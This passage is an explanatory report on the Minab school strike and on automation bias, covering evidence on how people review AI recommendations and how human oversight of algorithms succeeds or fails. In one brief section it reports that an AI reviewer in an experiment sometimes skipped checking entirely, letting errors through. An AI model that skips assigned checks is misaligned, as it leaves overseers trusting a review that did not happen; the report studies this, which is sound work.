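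Commanders can also order target vetting, in which officials look at new images and at any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this step on the opening day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

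Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds on a Saturday morning, during classes. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45. But a father who lost two sons told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. He heard three or four explosions. Some may have come from the base next door, where a video shows a Tomahawk striking a building near the school.

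### How many people died

Iranian state media gave the highest figures. In March they reported at least 175 deaths, and Cohen cites a later state media count of 168 children and 14 adults. The general prosecutor in Minab gave a lower final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the prosecutor's categories: 73 boys and 47 girls who attended the school, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a pregnant teacher's unborn child.

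The investigative outlet Drop Site News, which interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, also reported at least 156 deaths, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in March | At least 175 | Many |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen cites it in July | 182 | 168 |
| General prosecutor in Minab | 156 | 120 pupils |
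| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Three of the counts give 156 deaths, including 120 children. Their agreement is weaker confirmation if Amnesty and Drop Site relied on the prosecutor's list. The prosecutor's figure is probably the best available, because it is the only one broken down into categories that add up to the total. Nobody has publicly explained why state media counted 48 more children.

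### What is established and what rests on unnamed officials

The US government has never publicly accepted responsibility, but there is little reason to doubt that it was responsible. Eight munitions experts identified a Tomahawk in the video from near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, though President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have fired the missile. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the US military's preliminary investigation had found the United States responsible.

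Less is certain about how the mistake happened.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base long before the strike | Commercial satellite images, which outsiders can check |
| An American missile hit the school | Video, expert identification and officials' accounts of the preliminary investigation |
| An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 | Unnamed people familiar with the investigation |
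| Commanders approved the site despite an alert about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| No civilian-harm team reviewed the site | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation |
| Some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation |

Several news organisations have published similar accounts, but they may share some sources, so their reports aren't necessarily independent. The sources may also have reasons to shift blame. An intelligence official might prefer to say that commanders ignored warnings, while a Centcom officer might prefer to say that the DIA supplied bad data.

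The early accounts also differ on what planners thought they were hitting. One person told The Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, and the later reports describe a naval facility.

Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the school was on an active IRGC missile base, according to *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, a report in the partisan Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. The Washington Post reports that the school may still have had ties to the IRGC's navy. But a base next door does not make a school a lawful target, and *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026) finds no sign that anyone used the building for military purposes at the time.

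### Who was supposed to notice the old intelligence

Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company wasn't responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was to blame.

Both accounts could be true. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Software can therefore work as specified while its users rely on a check that nobody is making, which would be a case of automation bias.

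Bo wrote in March that systems of this kind have functions that flag how recent the data is and prompt further checks. If Maven had these functions, the staff's expectation was reasonable, and someone may have failed to set them up properly.

CNN's report also describes alerts in the databases that supply target records, but none of the published accounts establishes whether those alerts appeared on Maven users' screens. If they didn't, the system lost a warning when it merged its sources, much as a flood map becomes misleading without its exclusion mask. If they did, the staff had the flag they were expecting, and the failure lay with whoever overrode it. The Pentagon's investigators could presumably settle this by checking what Maven displayed for the site.

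### Which single change would have prevented the strike

Officials and commentators have blamed outdated data, haste, staff cuts and reliance on AI. All four may have contributed. One way to compare them is to ask, for each one, whether the missiles would still have hit the school if only that factor had been different.

The strike would almost certainly not have happened if someone had corrected the record after 2019. MIDB also holds the military's no-strike lists, so a correct entry could have protected the building. But no agency can keep every record current. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the United States began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Linking the analyst's tool to the database would have been less certain to prevent the strike, since later reviewers looked at the same building and didn't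 change its record.

More time would have helped only if somebody had spent it checking this record. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years, so the mistake had gone uncorrected even through long periods without the time pressure of war. In the weeks before the strike, analysts were prioritizing mobile and more dangerous sites, and they might well have spent an extra week on those too.

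A full team of ten would have made no difference if commanders still left it out of planning, though a former Pentagon official quoted by Hürriyet Daily News called the strike a natural result of the staff cuts. If its review had been mandatory, the team would have had a good chance of spotting the school, because its job included looking for civilians around a target. But each member would have had more than 100 targets to review, and Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether their checks would have been enough.

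Removing Maven wouldn't have corrected the record either, because planners working by hand from MIDB would have found the same naval facility. A former senior defence official cautioned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, and said it would be surprising if the site hadn't already been on a target list. Bo, relying on early reporting by The New York Times, also considers human error the main cause and Claude an unlikely one.

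The case against the software is stronger on the number of targets. CSIS says that the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. If that is right, Centcom could have struck only about 100 targets without it, and the school might not have been one of them. The school could still have made the shorter list, because the IRGC's navy was a priority. But if Maven made so many strikes possible, it also contributed to how little attention each target received.

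The most practical change would have been to keep any site with an outdated-record alert off the strike list until someone had looked at a recent image of it. The painted walls, the soccer pitch and the people in the yard would probably have been enough to stop the approval. The rule would have required no new database or extra team, but it would have worked only if CNN's sources are right that the school's record carried an alert.

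Such a rule might have forced Centcom to strike fewer targets on the first day or to start later because, according to Aydogan's summary of CNN's report, much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Delaying only the strike on the school site would have done little to hold up the operation, since it was one of more than 1,000 targets and the building would still have been there the next day.

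### Re-checking by software

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They look for anything that should disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The published accounts don't include the number of anomalies or false alarms.

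These functions can find a contradiction only in data they can access. If the 2019 note had stayed in its unconnected tool, re-reading the official record would still have shown a naval facility. Comparing the record with outside information is more promising. Some targeting experts suggest an automatic check against public sites such as Google Maps, which would send anything odd to a person, and the Pentagon announced a similar AI project in June. Such a check might well have caught the school, since its play area had been visible on Google Earth since 2017.

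A better flag won't help if commanders can override it as easily as they reportedly did in February. Retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### The investigations

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By 11 March it had opened a formal investigation, according to Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the investigation and submitted the findings in April.

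The third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant images and intelligence, hadn't begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace this stage. The sources also said that Centcom had restricted access to the interviews with those involved, and that the interviews could have helped commanders still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

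Senator Tim Kaine asked the Defense Secretary in July what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens after they report them. Kaine (2026) also asked why the school had stayed on the list for years.

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a UN-backed body, went further than the Pentagon leaks and concluded that the United States had not met its duty to check, as far as it could, whether the school was a military target. It said this failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

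The legal dispute is largely about what the attackers knew. Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that those responsible knowingly accepted the risk. That evidence is stronger if commanders did override an alert. US officials have answered that "the United States does not target civilians". This doesn't address the complaint about verification. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already argued in March that the military had to take all feasible precautions even if nobody meant to hit a school.

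Trump said in July that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. He also suggested that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated, but offered no evidence.

The Pentagon had not published its report by mid-October, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers had told some staff that it would not appear until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, but the Pentagon had not made a final decision on timing. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing, so even if the bill becomes law, the 30 days may not have started.

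## Reviewing the output: what a human can and cannot check

At Minab, a senior officer reportedly had to approve any site whose record was out of date, but the school stayed on the strike list. Approval protects against mistakes only if the approver can find them. The convoy's dispatcher faces a milder version of this problem at 06:00 on Tuesday, when the system estimates a 73 percent chance that the bridge is impassable and recommends the detour. The dispatcher has to accept or reject that advice.

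### Sorting the claims

A recommendation depends on many smaller claims. The dispatcher can check some of them on the screen and others only with outside information, but nobody can verify the rest before the trucks leave.

| When a reviewer can check it | Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | Monday's radar image has water over the road on both banks | Open the image and its exclusion mask |
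| On the screen | The satellite passed at 18:00 on Monday | Read the time of the pass, not the delivery time |
| On the screen | The detour is cheaper at 73 percent | Redo the cost-loss sum |
| With outside information | The bridge deck is 3 metres above the river's normal level | Ask the roads department what has changed since 2014 |
| With outside information | The flood map and the rainfall forecast are independent | Ask the map's producer whether its software uses forecasts |
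| With outside information | The trucks have stopped because of the river | Ask the haulier about night driving and the phone company about its mast |
| Not before the outcome | The chance is 73 percent | Compare many such estimates with what happened |
| Not before the outcome | No better option exists | Look for one, though failing to find one proves nothing |

The on-screen checks are quick and catch mistakes such as an agent requesting the wrong day's map. But a dispatcher who makes only these checks may become too confident, because none of them shows whether the bridge survey is still accurate.

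A single crossing isn't enough to test the 73 percent figure. The screen also won't show an option that nobody listed, such as sending a motorcyclist ahead.

Designers can make more claims checkable from the output alone. If the flood map carried a note that its software had used the rainfall forecast, the dispatcher could spot the double counting without a phone call.

### Checking a map against itself

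Suppose the flood map is misaligned by 40 metres and shows the river covering a dry road, so the system recommends a detour. The dispatcher opens the merged map, sees water across the road and approves. The map and the recommendation agree because the system derived the recommendation from the map, so the dispatcher's approval adds almost no evidence that the road is flooded.

A dispatcher's approval adds little evidence that a recommendation is sound if the dispatcher has only the merged map. Suppose 90 percent of the system's recommendations are sound, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the dispatcher approves 95 percent of the sound ones and 90 percent of the unsound ones. An approval then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the chance that the recommendation is sound from 90 to 90.5 percent. If the dispatcher also phones someone beside the road,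 and so approves only 20 percent of the unsound recommendations but still 95 percent of the sound ones, the ratio is 4.75 and the chance rises to 97.7 percent.

A second reviewer may not catch many more errors. If two people each miss 40 percent of the errors independently, only 16 percent get past both. But if they miss errors because the merged map hides them, both will miss the same ones, and 40 percent will still get through.

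### Why missing warnings are harder to find

A reviewer can find false alarms by checking only the items the system flagged. Suppose a district has 1,000 roads and the system marks 30 as flooded, 10 of them wrongly. It also misses 5 flooded roads. If each road takes ten minutes to check by phone, a dispatcher can check the 30 marked roads in five hours and find all 10 false alarms, an average of half an hour each. Finding the 5 missed floods means checking the other 970 roads, which takes about 162 hours, or about 32 hours for each one found.

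Software that reviews written work has a similar weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Seven is a small number, and Litvak did not count false alarms, but the pattern is consistent with reviewers mostly checking what a text contains.

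### The flight-simulator experiments

The classic experiments on automation bias date from the 1990s. Skitka describes one in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events. The experimenters told them that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong.

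Over 100 events, the aid gave no warning of six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3 percent). Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. The aided students also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent) although the correct reading was on the same screen.

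The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. An agency that tracked only the total would see an improvement but miss the new kinds of error.

These students made more errors of commission than of omission, but that doesn't necessarily contradict the point about missing warnings. The simulator had only four gauges and a small map to watch, so a student who wanted to find an unannounced event knew where to look. A dispatcher with 970 unmarked roads doesn't know which ones to check.

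On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can doubt a machine's reliability and still rely on it to monitor events for them.

Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. A second crew member didn't reduce either kind of error. Neither did telling students they must verify the aid's instructions, or adding the word "Verify" to each one. Teaching them about automation bias reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions.

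Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, yet they wrote afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Reviewers' accounts of what they would check are therefore weak evidence of how they behave in practice.

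Reviewers' memories of what they saw can also be wrong. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected signs that weren't there. An agency that wants to know whether a dispatcher looked at the radar image should have the software record whether the dispatcher opened it.

In the same study, holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on how careful they were. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

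### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The students and pilots used simple warning systems. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study how people treat advice they believe comes from AI. About 46 percent agreed that AI is more accurate than people on balance, and 43 percent considered it dangerous.

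Each participant then classified ten pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, participants received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random. Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent. It was 25 percent for people who knew a little more and 16 percent for those who knew the most.

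Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They may be right, but the differences are small, and changing an answer was sometimes correct. The upper end of the curve also includes few people, since three quarters of the participants scored below about a third of the maximum for AI background.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier pictures, where the answer was visible, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of the trials in which the AI contradicted their first answer, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Among only those trials in which the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates are about 18 and 8 percent.

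Kahn and colleagues think that military training probably helped, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds without time pressure, they got 77 percent right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. But skill at the task is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets had more experience of AI.

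Both groups made the opposite error far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, so the cadets' training apparently did not help them accept good advice. Rejecting correct advice can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew disregarded correct output from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because everyone had to classify every aircraft. It therefore can't show whether cadets would notice a problem the system never mentioned.

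### When people and AI do better together

Ideally, a reviewer and the software should perform better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

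| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. Where people alone outperformed AI alone, however, the combination did better than either.

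Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this happens. In both, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was lower than the AI's own rate.

The cases that matter are those in which either the person or the AI is right, but not both. If their errors are independent, this happens with about 36 percent of the birds and 48 percent of the reviews. To reach 90 percent accuracy overall on the birds, people must have chosen the right answer in about 86 percent of these cases. With the reviews, they chose correctly in only about 60 percent of them, while always siding with the AI would have been right in 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at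 a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

The experiments were all published before July 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so a reviewer who looks at the same material as the software is now more likely to make the result worse. A dispatcher who can phone someone at the riverbank is better placed, because the call is an independent check.

### Doctors, pathologists and intelligence analysts

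Newer studies test professionals at their own work, and many come from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The experts performed better overall with the AI, but in about 7 percent of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

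The harm can be much smaller. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, which turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 477 cases (9.1 percent). Accuracy fell in 32 cases (0.6 percent), and only 12 of those met the strict definition of adopting the AI's error. That is about 15 gains for every loss. The trial doesn't show how well the pathologists caught the AI's mistakes, because an accurate model makes few.

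The results for doctors who consult language models are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In one by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion, but doctors using AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

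There is much less evidence on intelligence analysts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI for research in public sources, cites a study with only ten participants in which professional threat hunters accepted deliberately misleading content as genuine. The review also reports that experienced professionals with little practice using language models name false output and the difficulty of verifying it as their main obstacles. It advises treating a language model as a source that needs checking, like any other.

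Rates of automation bias measured in medicine shouldn't be applied to decisions about convoys or targets. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. During exercises, an agency can measure its own rate by occasionally showing dispatchers a recommendation it knows to be wrong.

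### Explanations, confidence figures and deciding first

Developers often add an explanation to the recommendation to help reviewers. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, this made no significant difference to performance. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, systematically biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the effect.

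Explanations may help when they make checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and one in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. The dispatcher can compare "Water on both banks at 18:00 on Monday; no later observation" with the image in seconds and see that the evidence is twelve hours old, whereas "The river is high and conditions are deteriorating" gives them nothing to check.

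Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the pooled experiments either. Such information can also mislead. At West Point, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed that the adviser had been extensively tested. This was sensible, but the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label did not indicate whether the advice was correct. A confidence figure helps a reviewer only if it is higher when the system is right, and the agency has to test whether it is.

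The most promising change is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. A dispatcher could look at the radar image and truck data, write down "detour" or "direct", and only then open the recommendation. Participants in the aircraft experiments also decided first, so their rates of automation bias may be lower than in an office where the recommendation appears first. However, deciding first takes time and may make people cling to a wrong answer.

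The evidence for forcing a delay before approval is weaker. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts under time pressure abandoned correct judgements no more often than those without it, although their errors were larger and they relied more on the AI. More time may therefore make the errors smaller but no less frequent. A dispatcher who has to wait two minutes before pressing "approve" may also spend the time looking at the same map instead of checking other information.

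### How much time each decision gets

The first day of the war with Iran involved more than 1,000 targets. If one person reviewed 1,000 decisions in 24 hours without a break, each would get

24 × 60 × 60 / 1,000 = 86.4 seconds.

Twenty people working in parallel around the clock could give each decision 20 times as long, or about 29 minutes. If they work eight-hour shifts, only a third are on duty at any moment, and the time falls to about 9.6 minutes. Having two people review every decision halves that to 4.8 minutes.

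A reviewer with 86 seconds can read a recommendation, check the date of an image and glance at the picture. Given 29 minutes, the reviewer could also find a newer image and phone someone, which is enough to check many of the claims in the second group of the table if the call is answered. US Army leaders wanted 1,000 decisions an hour, and at that rate even twenty reviewers dividing the work would have only 72 seconds for each decision.

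These averages assume that decisions arrive evenly. If 500 of the 1,000 arrive in the first two hours, and all twenty reviewers are on duty, each decision gets 4.8 minutes. The reviewers will have plenty of time later, but too late to help with the first 500.

Reviewers may also divide their time unevenly, and some may stop checking altogether. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up any figure in a draft about company accounts. In almost every review, it checked either nothing or everything, depending on whether checking seemed worthwhile. In all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed an error, it fixed the error. The remaining errors got through because it hadn't looked. The experiment didn't test people, but a dispatcher who has approved 200 good recommendations in a row has a similar reason to stop checking.

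### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments let officials use algorithms for serious decisions only if a person oversees the algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that set this condition and argues that they have two flaws.

The first is that people can't do what the rules ask. They follow wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often replace a good answer with a worse one. Some guidance treats frequent agreement with the machine as a sign that reviewers aren't really checking, which could encourage them to overrule it just to appear independent. Suppose a system that chooses between two roads is right 90 percent of the time, and a dispatcher reverses a random tenth of its choices. The share of right choices falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent.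 Overruling the system helps only if more than half of the overruled choices were wrong.

The second flaw follows from the first. If the reviewer can't catch the errors, the rule makes a bad system look safe, which makes the system more likely to be adopted. Green cites a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The court worried about the program's errors and biases, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. Green argues that if the court didn't trust the program without a judge, it needed evidence that judges could correct it.

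Oversight rules can also shift blame from the organization that chose a system to the person who used it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective had been careless, but the chief's department had chosen to use the system.

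The later experiments partly address this problem. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the lung pathologists gained far more than they lost. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, for example from asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion, but doubts that training and design can solve the whole problem.

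None of these answers addresses the second flaw. Even if a pathologist catches errors in a trial, a hospital can still buy a worse system and point to the pathologist as its safeguard. But Green's evidence for this flaw consists of examples rather than measurements, so it is hard to say how often oversight rules bring bad systems into use.

The argument is strongest for claims that a reviewer can't check at the time, such as a judge being told how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The dispatcher can often find out whether there is water on a road, so it is more reasonable to rely on a person to catch a wrong flood map than a wrong probability.

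Green wants an agency to justify the algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval. He doesn't propose leaving the algorithm to decide alone. A relief agency could publish a test of its dispatchers, but an army would find public approval much harder to get because it keeps its targeting methods secret.

### A review that found no errors

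The American defence contractor Leidos sells software called RAVe, which turns scanned nautical charts into structured map data. The company's *AI in Geospatial Intelligence* (2026) reports that analysts who reviewed the output "were unable to identify errors in the resulting products". Leidos presents this as proof of precision and claims more than 99.99 percent accuracy.

When analysts report no errors in a batch of charts, the charts may have had almost none, or the analysts may have been poor at finding them. Suppose a batch contains ten errors. If the analysts have an 80 percent chance of spotting each one, independently, the chance that they find none is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they have only a 5 percent chance of spotting each one, the chance that they find none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A report of no errors is therefore strong evidence that the charts have few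 errors only if the analysts are good at spotting them.

The accuracy figure is also inconclusive. A set of charts with 100,000 features could have ten errors and still be 99.99 percent accurate, and one of those errors could be a missing rock that endangers a ship. Leidos doesn't give the number of analysts or charts, or say how it measured accuracy.

A buyer could plant errors before the review to find out whether analysts report few errors because the charts are good or because they miss them. If analysts find 18 of 20 planted errors and nothing else, the charts are probably good. If they find only 2, the review provides very little evidence about the charts. Some of the planted errors should be deletions, such as a missing rock, because these leave nothing on the chart for an analyst to question.

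## Dividing the work between system and analyst

The convoy's dispatcher reviews one recommendation at a time, but a large agency's software produces far more than its staff can read. Someone at the agency has to decide which outputs a person checks and how analysts spend the rest of their time.

### How the analyst's job is changing

Imagery analysts used to start with a picture and count the vehicles in it, but the NGA now buys some of these counts. According to *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025), the satellite company Maxar Intelligence won a contract to detect aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at sites around the world. Maxar collects the images with its own satellites and a partner's, runs its models on them and has to deliver the results within hours. An NGA analyst may therefore see a list of the objects at a site before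 seeing an image of it.

Suppose the list shows 40 railcars at a border yard that usually holds 15. The analyst can order a closer image to see what the cars are carrying. She should also check the reference database, because the figure of 15 may date from before someone extended the yard. She then looks nearby for fuel trucks and guards, which would suggest an army is moving in, or grain trucks, which would suggest the harvest. Finally, she decides whether the report goes out under her agency's name.

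The analyst also has to test the supplier. Maxar validates its models with another company, Enabled Intelligence, which is useful but doesn't give the buyer an independent check, because the validator works with the seller. The NGA could get one by including in its order some sites where it already knows the true count.

Whitworth told Breaking Defense that the NGA labels its machine-generated products because commanders, the Defense Secretary and the President need to know when no person has worked on them. Those readers also need to know how often such products are wrong, which the agency can learn only by auditing them.

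Military staff are quickly learning to operate these systems. The U.S. Army (2026) reports that it taught its first Maven trainers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, from 23 to 27 February 2026, and is developing a standard eight-hour operator course. Its staff college also plans to add Maven to the core curriculum. In its report, the Army emphasizes practical use and faster, better-informed decisions, but doesn't mention practice in finding the system's mistakes. Operators can probably learn the software in eight hours, but they probably can't learn enough about a region in that time to question a target record.

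NATO's version of Maven became fully operational on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). By then, its users had built about 50 applications on it. In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), Colonel Arnel David, who runs the programme, predicted that hundreds of users would be building applications by the end of the year. Officers now have the added job of writing software, and someone else has to test it. If one officer's application confuses nautical miles with kilometres, everyone who uses it will get the wrong distances.

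Some allies are uncomfortable with this. AFCEA reports that the Dutch House of Representatives wants an alternative to Palantir's products within two years, and that France tested its own system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise. A second system would also let commanders compare its output with Maven's, although both would repeat the same error if they used the same outdated record.

### Whether analysts gain time for judgement

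The NGA's own figures suggest that at least some of the time saved by automation has gone into producing more publications, though supporters argue that automation takes over dull work to give analysts more time to think. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, reported a nearly eightfold increase in "key publication rates" over three years. If the same number of people had written all of these publications in the same hours, each would have received about an eighth of the time it used to. The real reduction is probably smaller, since software may have written some of them and the staff may have grown. Whitworth presented the increase as an achievement and didn't mention how much time each publication received.

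Staff cuts can also use up the saved time. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps its developers follow the department's guidelines on responsible AI. By February 2026 only three were filled, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which draws on a Government Accountability Office report. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so each of the three people would have over 100 to cover. Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk even further before the Minab strike. There is no evidence that automation caused either cut, but both left fewer people to catch mistakes.

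The evidence on lost skill is better in medicine than in intelligence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The clinics weren't running an experiment, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

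Some skills seem to fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If imagery analysts are similar, they may still recognise a tank long after they have lost the habit of noticing when something doesn't fit. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of imagery analysts.

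New analysts may have the bigger problem. In an interview on Audioboom, Whitworth said the NGA needs "the best in the business" to train its detection models, and mentioned staff with more than 40 years at the agency. Those people became experts by reading thousands of ordinary images. If software now reads the ordinary images, an agency has to set some aside for beginners, or it will eventually have nobody qualified to correct the software.

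### American analytic standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets nine standards for analysts' reports in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Reports must describe how old and how reliable their sources are, consider other explanations, and separate evidence from assumptions. If the argument depends on an assumption, the report should state what follows if the assumption is wrong.

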